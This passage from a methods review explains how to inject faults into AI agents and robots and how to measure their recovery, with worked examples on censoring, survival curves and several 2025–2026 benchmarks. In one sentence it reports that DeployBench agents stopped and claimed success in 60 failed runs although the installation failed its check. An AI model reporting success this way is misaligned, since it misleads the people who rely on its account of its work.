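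In a task with ten calls, the injector selects at least one fault in 89% of runs, but the agent sees one in only 19%. An agent that gave up at the first fault it saw would still complete about 81% of the tasks it normally solves. Faults that reach the agent are also easy to overcome, because a repeated call has a 97.9% chance of success. Partial and empty responses make up 7% of the injected faults and reach the agent in about one call in 700, although partial data led to the most false answers in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment.

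The paper's text describes these attempts as retries by the agent, and the code that ran may differ from the pseudocode. If the code that ran matches the pseudocode, the near-perfect scores partly measure how rarely the agents had to recover, and they understate the differences between models because every model had the same help. Rabanser and colleagues note that their perturbations cover only some of the changes agents face in practice.

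Many deployed systems have automatic retries, so a test of the whole system should include them. The result then reflects the agent and its retry software together. To measure what the agent contributes, a tester should also run the test with the harness's retries switched off, and report how many faults reached the agent.

Jarmak's rule is that the harness must not repair the system it measures. To check this, Jarmak recommends a negative control, a deliberately naive program that restarts from the beginning without checking what it has already done. If this program is interrupted after an outside action has taken effect, it should repeat that action. If it passes the test, the harness is probably hiding the damage or not interrupting the program at the intended moment. An agent that stops at the first error could serve the same purpose for tool faults. Such an agent would have scored about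 81% on ten-call tasks with Rabanser and colleagues' injector, which would have revealed the problem.

### Injected and natural failures

Injected faults may differ from the ones that occur in use. For example, researchers simulating hardware errors most often flipped a single bit, but detailed simulation showed that many realistic hardware faults corrupt several bits at once. *Hamartia*, a framework for injecting hardware errors, addresses this mismatch. Jarmak similarly advises choosing faults based on failures seen in production rather than on how easy they are to inject.

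*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied failures that arose without being injected. Five models each attempted 51 tasks that involved installing and running the software behind published research papers on a new machine, and they succeeded in 74 of 255 runs. Commands failed because of missing packages, incompatible versions and old code. The study used keyword rules to sort the agent's response to each failed command into five categories.

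| Label | The agent's response | Share in successful runs | Share in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Reads logs, source code or documentation | 30.5% | 22.3% |
| Adapt | Changes the command or the environment | 22.5% | 14.1% |
| Loop | Keeps waiting or repeats without real change | 41.0% | 56.9% |
| Abort/Finish | Stops or writes its final report | about 4% | about 6% |
| Other | Repeats the exact command or does something else | 2.2% | 1.2% |

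Agents inspected and adapted more in successful runs, but this does not show that those responses caused the success. Failed runs had about 13 failed commands each and successful runs about six, so the agents that looped may have faced harder problems. One model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, also received 85% of the Loop labels. It rarely set a time limit on its commands, and the shell tool often stopped waiting before they had finished. The rules count such a timeout as a failed command and further waiting as a loop, so part of the difference comes from how this model used the tool.

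These labels would also need to change for a test with injected faults. Repeating the exact command is labeled Other, but it is often the best response to a transient fault. Many of the failures in *DeployBench*, such as a missing package, persist until the agent fixes them.

Injecting a fault lets the tester see what a particular problem causes, because the tester knows when the problem began and can compare the run with a clean one. Natural failures show which problems occur and how often, but they can lack a clear starting point. In 60 of the failed *DeployBench* runs, the agent stopped and reported success although the installation did not pass the final check. There may be no failed command to mark when such a run went wrong.

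### Breaking a live service

Much of the current practice comes from chaos engineering, in which companies deliberately break parts of their own services to check that the rest keeps working. In 2003, Amazon began holding "game days" with planned major failures. In 2011, Netflix introduced Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off random servers during working hours, while customers were using the service. Later Netflix tools simulated the loss of a group of data centres or an entire region.

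A live test includes real traffic and real dependencies, which a test environment can only imitate. It can also harm real customers, so the tester limits its scope. The shop could inject faults into 2% of its 1,000 daily questions, leave out refunds and bookings, and run the test only while staff are available to step in. At most 20 customers a day would then get a wrong answer because of the fault. At that rate, collecting 1,000 disrupted answers would take 50 days.

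The tester sets conditions for stopping the test in advance, such as more than three wrong answers in an hour, any unauthorised booking, or a loss of monitoring. The injector should switch itself off after a fixed time, and the monitor should not depend on the component being disrupted.

Stopping the fault does not erase false notes the agent made, so the tester needs a copy of the agent's memory from before the test and a list of every action the agent took during the test. The tester also has to include runs that meet a stop condition in the results, because leaving them out would remove the worst cases.

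## Measuring recovery time

Recovery time runs from a stated starting event to the moment the system meets the recovery criterion. The injection log shows when the fault began and ended, but the tester still has to choose the starting event, the ending event and the unit of measurement. These choices can change the result severalfold, so "the system recovers in six minutes" means little unless they are reported too.

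### Starting and stopping the clock

Suppose the shop's staff notice at 10:25 that the agent is repeating false notes from the one-minute outage at 10:00, and they finish correcting the notes at 10:27. The recovery took 27 minutes from the start of the outage, 26 minutes from its end and two minutes from when staff noticed the problem.

The time from onset covers the whole period of poor service that customers experience. The time from the end of the disruption is more useful for comparing systems that went through outages of different lengths, because it leaves out the outage itself. It can be long even when the cause disappears at once. In an airport simulation in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, runway capacity returns as soon as a storm clears, but the queue of aircraft takes longer to disappear. The time from the end of the disruption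 can't be measured for a permanent fault, which has no end, and it is negative when a system recovers by switching to a second database while the first is still down.

The time from detection measures how fast people or software repair a problem after they notice it, so slow detection does not increase it. If the staff had noticed the false notes at 12:25 and corrected them by 12:27, the time from detection would still be two minutes. A silent fault may never be detected.

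Recovery time can be measured to the first performance reading above the threshold, or to the start of a period in which performance stays above it. Some tests instead measure to the end of a repair action, such as a restart, before anyone has checked whether performance returned.

Users notice recovery time in seconds and minutes, but these measurements depend on the hardware, the network and the current load on a hosted model. Counts of steps and model calls are easier to reproduce. Counting calls also partly measures the resources used in recovery, but it leaves out waiting time. For example, an agent that waits ten minutes for the database and then makes one query has recovered in one call. The length of a step varies from a fraction of a second for a robot to five minutes in the power-grid simulation described below. A fourth measure is extra work, the effort beyond what the same part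 of the task normally takes.

### One curve, several recovery times

Suppose a system normally solves 90% of its tasks, and the recovery threshold is 85%. A disruption lasts from minute 10 to minute 15. Each reading is the share of tasks solved in the minute starting at the stated time.

| Minute | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
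| Share solved | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Let B be the baseline, θ the threshold and P(t) the reading at minute t. The usual measures are then:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of drop | B − lowest P(t) | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Time to first crossing | First t after the drop with P(t) ≥ θ, minus the starting time | 16 − 10 = 6 minutes |
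| Time to sustained return | First t after the drop with P(t), P(t + 1) and P(t + 2) all ≥ θ, minus the starting time | 19 − 10 = 9 minutes |
| Recovered level | Mean of P(t) over a stated period after the sustained return | (0.87 + 0.88 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.88 |
| Lost area | Sum of (B − P(t)) × the length of each interval | 2.20 |

Both times in this table start at the onset. If an alarm went off at minute 13, the same curve gives six recovery times, ranging from one minute to nine:

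| Clock starts at | First crossing | Sustained return |
|---|---|---|
| Onset, minute 10 | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Detection, minute 13 | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| End of disruption, minute 15 | 1 minute | 4 minutes |

The first crossing may be due to chance. If the system handles 100 tasks a minute, a reading near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.036, so the readings of 0.86 and 0.84 are hardly different. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 also shortens the time to a sustained return from nine minutes to six, which is one reason to fix the margin in advance.

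At 100 tasks a minute, a lost area of 2.20 means the system solved 220 fewer tasks than it normally would have: 175 fewer during the disruption and 45 fewer afterwards. A tester who stopped adding at the first crossing would miss 25 of the 220. The lost area counts every unsolved task equally, so it doesn't measure whether the system did any harm in the meantime.

If a system settles below its baseline, its lost area keeps growing. At a steady 0.88 it loses another 0.02 every minute, or 1.2 every hour, so any reported lost area needs a stated end point. If a system settles above its baseline, later gains cancel earlier losses. *RESMETRIC* (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025) notes that one published measure of average loss can become negative for this reason.

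### Runs that never recover

Suppose a tester repeats the disruption ten times and watches each run for 15 minutes. Seven runs recover, after 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 minutes, and three have not recovered when the test ends. Those three runs are censored, meaning that their recovery times are unknown but longer than 15 minutes.

| Summary | Treatment of the three censored runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
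| Mean of the recovered runs | Left out | 5.4 minutes |
| Median over all runs | Counted as longer than 15 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mean capped at 15 minutes | Counted as exactly 15 minutes | 8.3 minutes |

The median here is the time by which half of the runs had recovered. It would stay at 6 minutes if the tester watched for 30 minutes and saw no further recoveries, but the capped mean would rise to 12.8 minutes. If more than half of the runs fail to recover, there is no median, and the tester can instead report the share that recovered by a fixed time.

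Leaving out the censored runs can also make the better of two systems look slower. If a second system matched the first system's seven recovery times and recovered after 20 minutes in the other three runs, it would clearly be better, because it recovered every time. But its mean recovery time would be 9.8 minutes, compared with 5.4 for the first system's recovered runs.

Runs in which performance never fell below the threshold need separate treatment, because counting them as zero would mix robustness into the average.

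A survival curve shows the share of runs that have not yet recovered at each point in time, which gives more information than a single figure. The name comes from medicine, where the curve shows the share of patients still alive. For the ten runs, the curve starts at 100%, falls to 90% at minute 3, 70% at minute 4, 60% at minute 5, 50% at minute 6, 40% at minute 7 and 30% at minute 9, and then stays flat. The area under the curve up to minute 15 is 8.3 minutes, the same as the capped mean.

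The Kaplan–Meier method, the usual way to draw the curve, also handles runs that stop at different times. Each time a run recovers, the tester multiplies the current unrecovered share by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of runs that recover at that moment and n is the number still unrecovered and under observation just before it.

Suppose a power cut had ended one of the three unrecovered runs after four and a half minutes. That run would count until the power cut and then drop out, leaving six runs under observation. The curve would still be at 70% after minute 4, but the recovery at minute 5 would lower it to 70% × 5/6, or 58%, and the recovery at minute 6 would lower it to 47%.

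This calculation assumes that the interrupted run was as likely to recover as the six that continued. That is reasonable if a power cut or a fixed time limit ended the run. If the tester stops runs early because they look hopeless, the assumption fails and the curve overstates the chance of recovery.

### Failure as a competing outcome

Some runs end in a way that rules out recovery, such as when a robot breaks the part it was assembling. Statisticians call this kind of terminal failure a competing outcome because it prevents the outcome under study. These runs differ from censored runs, which might have recovered if the tester had watched for longer.

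Suppose the three unrecovered runs had instead failed permanently at minute 2. If the tester treats them as censored, they drop out of the calculation, and the remaining seven all recover. The survival curve then reaches zero at minute 9, with a median of 5 minutes. A reader would conclude that the system always recovers within 9 minutes, although it never recovered in three of the ten runs.

The correct method is to plot a separate curve for each outcome, showing the share of all runs that have reached it so far. Statisticians call this the cumulative incidence. In this example, the terminal failure curve reaches 30% at minute 2 and the recovery curve reaches 70% at minute 9. If some runs are also censored in the ordinary way, each new recovery adds S × d/n to the recovery curve, where S is the share of runs that had neither recovered nor failed just before that recovery. The failure curve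 grows by the same rule.

The censoring rules in a paper on robot control show how easily this distinction gets lost. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. The disturbances include moving the gripper by 5 millimetres, moving an object by 3 millimetres and applying a short burst of force while the robot inserts a part. Recovery time runs from the disturbance to the first moment when the model's predicted action is again within 1.5 standard deviations of the normal one. The paper censors a run under any of three conditions.

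| Condition for censoring | Assessment |
|---|---|
| The run fails within 500 milliseconds of the disturbance | Wrong: the failure is a competing outcome |
| The program that identifies the current phase of the task has low confidence for at least 200 milliseconds | Doubtful: confidence may be low because the robot is behaving abnormally |
| The run exceeds its time limit | Sound, if the limit was set in advance |

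The first rule excludes the fastest failures from the count. The rule may exist because a robot that jams a connector 300 milliseconds after a push has had little time to react, but that robot has still failed. The rules do not cover a run that fails after 800 milliseconds without recovering, so two testers could treat it differently.

Singh and colleagues report survival curves together with a median calculated from only the uncensored runs. For the ten runs above, that median would be 5 minutes instead of 6, and the gap grows with the share of censored runs. Their stopping point is also a first crossing, and it is based on the predicted action rather than the position of the part, so a model could return to its normal movements and still push the connector in beside the socket.

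### Four published ways to measure a curve

Published measures differ on where a dip in performance begins and ends. *RESMETRIC*, the tool by Koenig and colleagues, calculates the lowest level, the total time below a threshold, the area under the curve and several measures of each dip from a curve of performance over time. Its recovery rate is 1 divided by the length of the dip, so the time performance took to fall also affects the rate.

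The tool can identify dips as readings below a threshold, stretches between local peaks, or gaps between steady periods. On the worked curve, the threshold method finds two dips, lasting six and two minutes, because the reading of 0.86 splits the drop. Their average length is four minutes, although performance did not recover for good until nine minutes after the onset.

Koenig and colleagues found that this choice changed their results. They compared four models that identify gases in a pipeline and scored how much each model's resilience improved from one dip to the next. When they switched from local peaks to steady periods, two models' scores fell to zero, and a third model got no score because it had only one dip left. A model that was trained once and never updated got the best score under both methods, even though its accuracy stayed below the 80% threshold throughout and declined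 over time.

*RESMETRIC* also divides the area under the curve by the length of the observation period, which makes periods of different lengths comparable. This averaging hides short drops in long records. The example curve averages 0.72 over its 12 minutes. If the other 48 minutes of the hour are at the baseline, the hourly average is 0.86, which is above the threshold.

The tool offers two ratios for the level a system reaches after a dip. One divides the new level by the old one, and the other divides the performance regained by the performance lost. Suppose two systems start at 0.90 and settle at 0.85, one after falling to 0.80 and the other after falling to 0.10. The first ratio is 0.94 for both. The second is 0.50 for the system that fell slightly and 0.94 for the one that nearly collapsed, so it should always be reported with the depth of the drop.

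Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested an agent that relieves overloaded lines in a simulated power grid. They falsified the measurements the agent received but left the grid itself unchanged. They measure restorative time from the lowest reward (the score the agent is trained to maximise) after the disturbance to the highest reward that follows. Neither endpoint depends on the baseline. For the worked curve, this gives ten minutes, from minute 11 to minute 21. If a lucky reading of 0.93 came at minute 50, the result would be 39 minutes, although the system had recovered long before.

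The formula also gives a number for every run, including runs with no recovery. If performance falls until the grid fails, the lowest point is the last point, so the restorative time is zero.

Tjhay and colleagues calculated recovery time twice, once from the reward and once from how closely the grid's state matched an undisturbed run. The table gives the averages in steps of five simulated minutes.

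| Disturbance | Restorative time by reward | Restorative time by grid state |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 20% chance of a new one per step | 527 | 331 |
| Random errors, a new one at every step | 405 | 304 |
| Small calculated changes at every step | 467 | 452 |
| Attacks by a program trained to cause the most damage | 518 | 1,057 |

The agent recovered from the trained attacks slightly faster than from occasional random errors when recovery was measured by reward, but took more than three times as long when it was measured by grid state. Under the trained attacks, the grid also failed after less than 30% of the normal number of steps, so many of those runs probably ended before the agent could fully recover.

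When analysts mark by hand where a drop ends and a recovery begins, their results are hard to reproduce. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* instead trained classifiers to label every reading as normal, falling or recovering. The training data came from 457 simulated runs of wireless networks in which one, two or three of the four transmitters went out of service for 20 or 40 seconds.

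*Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* then calculated overall resilience scores from these labels and compared them with scores based on the true labels. The best classifiers' average error was below 1% on the wireless networks. On 270 runs of the airport simulation, which the classifiers had not seen in training, it ranged from 1.65% to 9.56%. Performance in the network runs always returned to its earlier level, so the paper gave readings after recovery the same label as readings before the disruption. The classifiers therefore had no examples of a system that settles at a lower level.

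*MTTR-A* (Barak Or, 2025), a preprint, adapts mean time to recovery, a standard measure for computer services, to groups of language-model agents. Its definition measures from when a fault is detected, but a later formula also includes the time needed to detect the fault, along with the times needed to choose and carry out a repair. In both the formula and the experiment, measurement ends when the repair action finishes, with no check that the agents' answers are right again.

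The experiment consisted of 200 simulated runs. The program registered faults at random or when a retrieved news article matched the query poorly, and then applied one of four repairs. The median recovery time was 6.21 seconds overall, 4.46 seconds for retrying a tool and 12.22 seconds for human approval. These figures depend on delays that the simulation generated, so the 12.22 seconds is not an estimate of how long a real person would take. Every run recovered, so the experiment did not test how failed recoveries are treated.

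The preprint also misreads one of its results. The average time between a recovery and the next fault was 6.73 seconds. With a recovery time of 6.21 seconds, the preprint's recovery ratio is 1 − 6.21/6.73, or 0.077. The preprint concludes that the system spent about 8% of its time on recovery. By its own formula for uptime, the system worked normally for 6.73 / (6.73 + 6.21), or 52% of the time, and spent the other 48% recovering. The ratio of 0.077 is a lower limit on uptime, and it is far below the actual uptime when faults are this frequent.

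### Counting the extra work

Two systems can finish the same number of tasks with very different amounts of effort. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measured this effort for agents that control a simulated robot in a home. It tested ten systems on 400 household tasks, such as finding an object and carrying it to another room, while changing the instructions, the objects or the physical conditions.

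The study's recovery cost covers the period from the first step at which the agent departs from normal execution (td) to the first step at which it returns (tr):

C = (1/W) × Σ (Δτ/τ*) × g, summed over the steps from td to tr

W is the work that would normally remain at td. The ratio Δτ/τ* is a step's duration divided by its normal duration. The intensity g combines three kinds of excess: planning and perception, movement and retries, and lost progress or added risk. Each excess is relative to the normal level at that stage of the task, and effort below that level counts as zero. The study also adjusts for how much these quantities normally vary.

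For example, if recovery takes three steps, each twice as long as normal, and g is 5 and W is 10, the result is 3 × 2 × 5 / 10, or 3. The same recovery near the end of the task, when W is 2, gives 15. A fair comparison therefore needs disturbances at the same points in the task.

| System | Success rate | Recovery cost | Highest tolerable stress (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 57.0% | 38.5 | 0.78 |
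| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.85 |
| SMART-LLM | 55.7% | 28.2 | 0.40 |
| The study's baseline system | 53.0% | 25.0 | 0.79 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.21 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.50 |
| CLARE | 28.4% | 21.6 | 0.72 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.72 |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeeded about equally often, at 56.3% and 55.8%, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times as high. The reported uncertainty is about four points for the success rates and five points for Reflexion's recovery cost, so the difference in recovery cost is far too large to be noise. CoPAL still used more simulation steps overall, with an average of 4,846 compared with Reflexion's 4,390.

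ReAct had the lowest cost but completed only 38.5% of its tasks. The formula uses the time at which the agent returns to normal, so the cost is undefined for episodes in which it never does. If the average excludes these episodes, a system that fails whenever recovery is hard will have a misleadingly low cost, just as the mean of the recovered runs was misleadingly short in the ten-run example. This may explain part of ReAct's low cost.

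The measure is also above zero without any disturbance. Among successful episodes, it averaged 11.6 in clean runs and 36.3 under physical disturbances, so a single score should be compared with the same system's scores in clean runs.

Recovery cost and completion did not always improve together. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* added a component that diagnoses problems such as an outdated object location and suggests a remedy to the planner. Recovery cost fell from 59.1 to 33.7, but completion under stress also fell, from 0.887 to 0.819. Another change, which made the agent stop waiting and either act or give up, raised completion from 0.833 to 0.917 but also raised recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6. All of these results come from simulation, and tests on physical robots remain future work.

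### How the choice of clock can flatter a system

*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) reports a router that recovers in less than a millisecond. The router stores an agent's tools as a network of possible routes. If a payment service fails, for example, the router marks it as unavailable and calculates the cheapest remaining route, perhaps through a second payment service, without calling a language model.

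Bholani defines recovery time as the time from the tool's failure until the agent resumes correct execution. But the sub-millisecond figure covers only the steps after detection: the alarm, the marking and the new route. It leaves out both the wait for the failed call to time out and the call to the replacement tool. According to the paper, a typical tool call takes 50 to 2,000 milliseconds.

Suppose the failed call takes 2 seconds to time out and the replacement call takes 0.2 seconds. The router then recovers in 2.2 seconds. Bholani estimates that agents that ask a language model what to do next need 1 to 2.5 seconds of extra thinking time, so they would recover in 3.2 to 4.7 seconds. The router is then faster by a factor of about two, rather than a thousand or more. Leaving out a delay that both systems share greatly inflates the ratio but doesn't change the difference between them, so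 Bholani's estimate of about 17 minutes saved over 500 failures a day is unaffected.

Only background checks would detect some failures. Bholani proposes running these every 5 to 30 seconds in production, so a failure could last 30 seconds before a check finds it. The 19 test scenarios used simulated tools and a simulated language model, so they did not measure any real waiting time. They also excluded tools that return wrong data, a failure the router might never detect.

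In live services, detection can take longer than the repair. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three software faults that worsened answers from the company's Claude models. The first began on 5 August 2025 and initially sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. The company began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

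| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fault begins, 5 August | Fix complete on Anthropic's own platform, 16 September | 42 days |
| Fault begins, 5 August | Company starts to deploy the fix, 4 September | 30 days |
| Investigation opens, late August | Company starts to deploy the fix, 4 September | Two weeks at most |
| Fault worsens, 29 August | Company starts to deploy the fix, 4 September | 6 days |

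The postmortem gives dates for repairs but no performance curve, so none of these intervals ends with a measured return to the earlier quality. Anthropic also used different end points in its notices. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted an early notice that dated a Sonnet 4 fault from 5 August to 4 September and called it resolved. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for the incident, reported fixes for every cause and no ongoing problems. According to the later postmortem, the routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, or Amazon's Bedrock service until 18 September.

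Anthropic gives several reasons why it was slow to detect the three faults. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

If traffic was steady, the long early phase (24 days at 0.8%) affected as many requests as 29 hours at the peak rate of 16%. The effect was uneven, because once a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

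## Missing and corrupted inputs

When a shop's order database fails, an AI agent that relies on it may receive an error message or an answer that looks normal but is wrong. Robots and vehicles have the same two problems when a camera goes dark or keeps sending an old picture. Testers can learn little about what went wrong from a single success score, because it combines several abilities that can fail separately.

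### Four stages of handling a fault

An agent that encounters a fault has to notice it, change its plan if the old one no longer works, restore the task, and avoid repeating an action that keeps failing. Kraishan measured each of these separately.

| Stage | Measure | A failure by the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | What the agent writes next treats the result as a problem | It reads a wrong delivery date and passes it on |
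| Changing the plan | The next action uses a different tool or different arguments | It reports that the database rejected its query, then sends the same query again |
| Restoring the task | The final state matches that of a clean run | It finds the order elsewhere but sends the parcel to an old address |
| Repeating failed actions | The agent calls the same tool at least three times in a row after the fault | It queries the database until it runs out of steps |

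An agent that misses wrong values needs a different remedy from one that understands an error message but keeps retrying anyway. Better checks on incoming data would help only the first.

The measure of plan changes is the weakest of the four. Repeating a call is often the right response to a timeout, but the measure counts it as a failure to change the plan. It also counts an agent that doesn't notice a wrong value and carries on as having changed its plan, because the agent's next call differs from the faulty one.

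Explicit and silent faults need separate tests because noticing them takes different abilities. An agent can notice an explicit fault by reading the error message. To notice a silent one, it has to compare the result with something else it knows, such as how many items a list held a moment earlier. Combining the scores can hide a serious weakness. If nine out of ten injected faults are explicit, an agent that notices 91% of explicit faults and 59% of silent ones has an overall detection rate of 88%, even though it misses about four in ten silent faults.

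### Loud and quiet failures

Kraishan's 1,920 trials covered six models, 24 tasks and five conditions (four faults and a clean run). Each model ran every task twice under each condition, and two of the models then repeated the whole set with an extra line in the prompt. Three of the faults, a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter, produced error messages. The fourth was silent. It let the call succeed but changed the result, for example by moving a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

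| Fault | Noticed | Recovered | Same tool three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | Not defined | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.85 |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.56 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of explicit faults and 58.8% of silent ones, in which a value was corrupted. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of clean runs in which the call under review had succeeded. If they would have reported a problem in the same share of faulty runs anyway, silent faults led them to report one in only about 44% of the remaining runs, compared with 88% for explicit faults.

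Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery below the 63.3% agreement between clean runs. The injector let later calls through normally, so a second call to the "missing" tool should have worked. This contradicts Kraishan's explanation that no retry can restore a lost capability. The agents may have failed because they believed the error message, so this result is weak evidence about how agents handle tools that are permanently gone.

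Agents often called the same tool repeatedly, but usually with new arguments. They made three or more identical calls in a row in fewer than 2% of disrupted runs.

Noticing a fault did not clearly help agents recover from it. They recovered in 55.6% of the runs in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they did not, but these rates are misleading because corrupted values were both the hardest fault to notice and one of the easiest to recover from. Within each type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. After also accounting for differences between models, the odds were 1.3 times as high, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

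Three of the six models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act. Kraishan paired each with a model from the same family that answers directly. Across 450 matched pairs of runs, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower (95% interval −9.3 to +4.5), which is not a clear difference. Some of the extra plan changes may be cases where the model missed a wrong value and moved on. The Qwen pair had by far the largest differences, and three pairs are too few to support a general claim about reasoning models.

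The extra line in the prompt told the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.5 points for its reasoning version, and neither change was significant. For silent faults, where the line should have helped most, detection fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

The experiment has several other limits:

- All tasks came from simulated environments in one family of benchmarks.
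- Every run stopped after 15 tool calls. This ended 27% of runs, some of which might have recovered with more time.
- A language model judged whether the agent had noticed the fault. It agreed with a human on 86% of 92 runs, and an agent that noticed a problem but wrote nothing about it counted as not noticing.
- Timeouts and corrupted values typically occurred at step 2, and the other two faults at step 5. The timeout is therefore the fairest comparison for the corrupted value.

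### ToolMaze

A silent fault can also persist, so retrying returns another wrong answer. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark in which each fault is either explicit or silent and either transient or permanent. Each of its 400 tasks is run once without a fault and once with each of the four combinations, for a total of 2,000 test instances. The table shows the average recovery rates of nine models whose prompt included a warning that tools might fail.

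| | Transient: only the first call fails | Permanent: every call to the tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: an error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent: an impossible or contradictory result | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The gap in recovery between explicit and silent faults is 53.8 points for transient faults and 20.5 for permanent ones, or 37 points on average. The gap is smaller for permanent faults because models recovered poorly from them even when they were explicit, which left less room for a drop when they were silent.

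The benchmark attaches the fault to whichever of several equivalent tools the agent tries first, so an agent cannot avoid it by choosing another route. The recovery rate covers only runs in which the agent met the fault:

Recovery rate = runs with a valid recovery / runs that met the fault

A valid recovery means retrying after a transient fault, taking another route after a permanent one, or stopping when no route remains. A quarter of the tasks have only one route, so stopping is the right response in 200 of the 1,600 instances with a fault. Counting these stops as recoveries rewards sensible behaviour, but an agent that stops has not met a recovery criterion based on its earlier performance. Reports should therefore count justified stops separately from restored tasks.

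The recovery cost of a single run measures unnecessary tool calls:

C = 1 − (c* / max(c, c*)) × s

Here c is the number of calls from the first faulty response to the end of the task, c* is the smallest number that would have been enough, and s is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. If four calls are enough and the agent succeeds with eight, the cost is 1 − 4/8, or 0.5. Any failed run costs 1. A model that fails half its tasks and completes the rest in the fewest possible calls gets the same average as one that always succeeds but uses twice the necessary calls. Runs in which the model never encounters the fault count as zero, so a model that often doesn't encounter it looks more efficient.

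ToolMaze found that silent faults severely reduce recovery, while Kraishan found no clear loss from corrupted values. The difference probably comes from what each study counted. Kraishan compared only end states, and a wrong number in the agent's report does not change the end state. ToolMaze required the agent to respond to the fault by retrying, rerouting or stopping.

Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point gain in success on tasks without faults, but only a 4.9-point gain in recovery rate. This suggests choosing a larger model is an inefficient way to improve recovery. The trend is only approximate, since the six models come from four developers and differ in more than size.

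### Warning the agent about faults

ToolMaze's warning had a much larger effect than the extra line in Kraishan's experiment, though not for every model. The table gives task success rates under each fault.

| Model | Prompt | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Standard | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| | With warning | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |
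| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Standard | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| | With warning | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Standard | 36.5% | 22.8% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| | With warning | 44.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% | 9.0% |

Without faults, Gemini succeeded on about 70% of tasks and Claude on about 77%. With the warning, both came close to those rates on explicit, transient faults but stayed well below them on the other three kinds.

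ToolMaze's warning gives the agent more guidance than Kraishan's line, which only instructs it to check. The warning tells the agent to look for missing fields and unreasonable values, mentions that other combinations of tools may work, and explains when to stop. The stopping instruction matches the scoring rule for tasks that can no longer be completed, so part of the gain on permanent faults may come from telling agents what counts as success.

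The experiments also used different standard prompts. Kraishan's already told agents to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, while ToolMaze's did not mention faults. ToolMaze's silent faults, such as a negative stock count, should also be easier to recognise than a number that is 20% too high. Kraishan notes that a short disclaimer did improve detection in an earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues, but the models in that experiment judged one result at a time instead of carrying out a longer plan.

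A specific warning therefore seems able to help some models handle recognisable faults, while a general request to check results may do nothing. A warning could also make agents distrust correct results. Kraishan tested for this and found no increase in false alarms. Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs with a fault, so their results do not show whether it causes needless retries or stops.

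### When a sensor drops out

A robot or vehicle that loses a sensor can hold the last reading, predict forward from it, switch to other sensors, or stop.

Holding the last reading when an input goes missing hides the fault. Suppose a delivery robot is 5 metres from a cart and approaching it at 2 metres a second when its distance sensor drops out for 0.5 seconds. At the end of the dropout, the held reading is still 5 metres, but the real distance is 4. The error is the relative speed multiplied by the time, 2 × 0.5, or 1 metre. The same dropout would cause no error if neither the robot nor the cart were moving.

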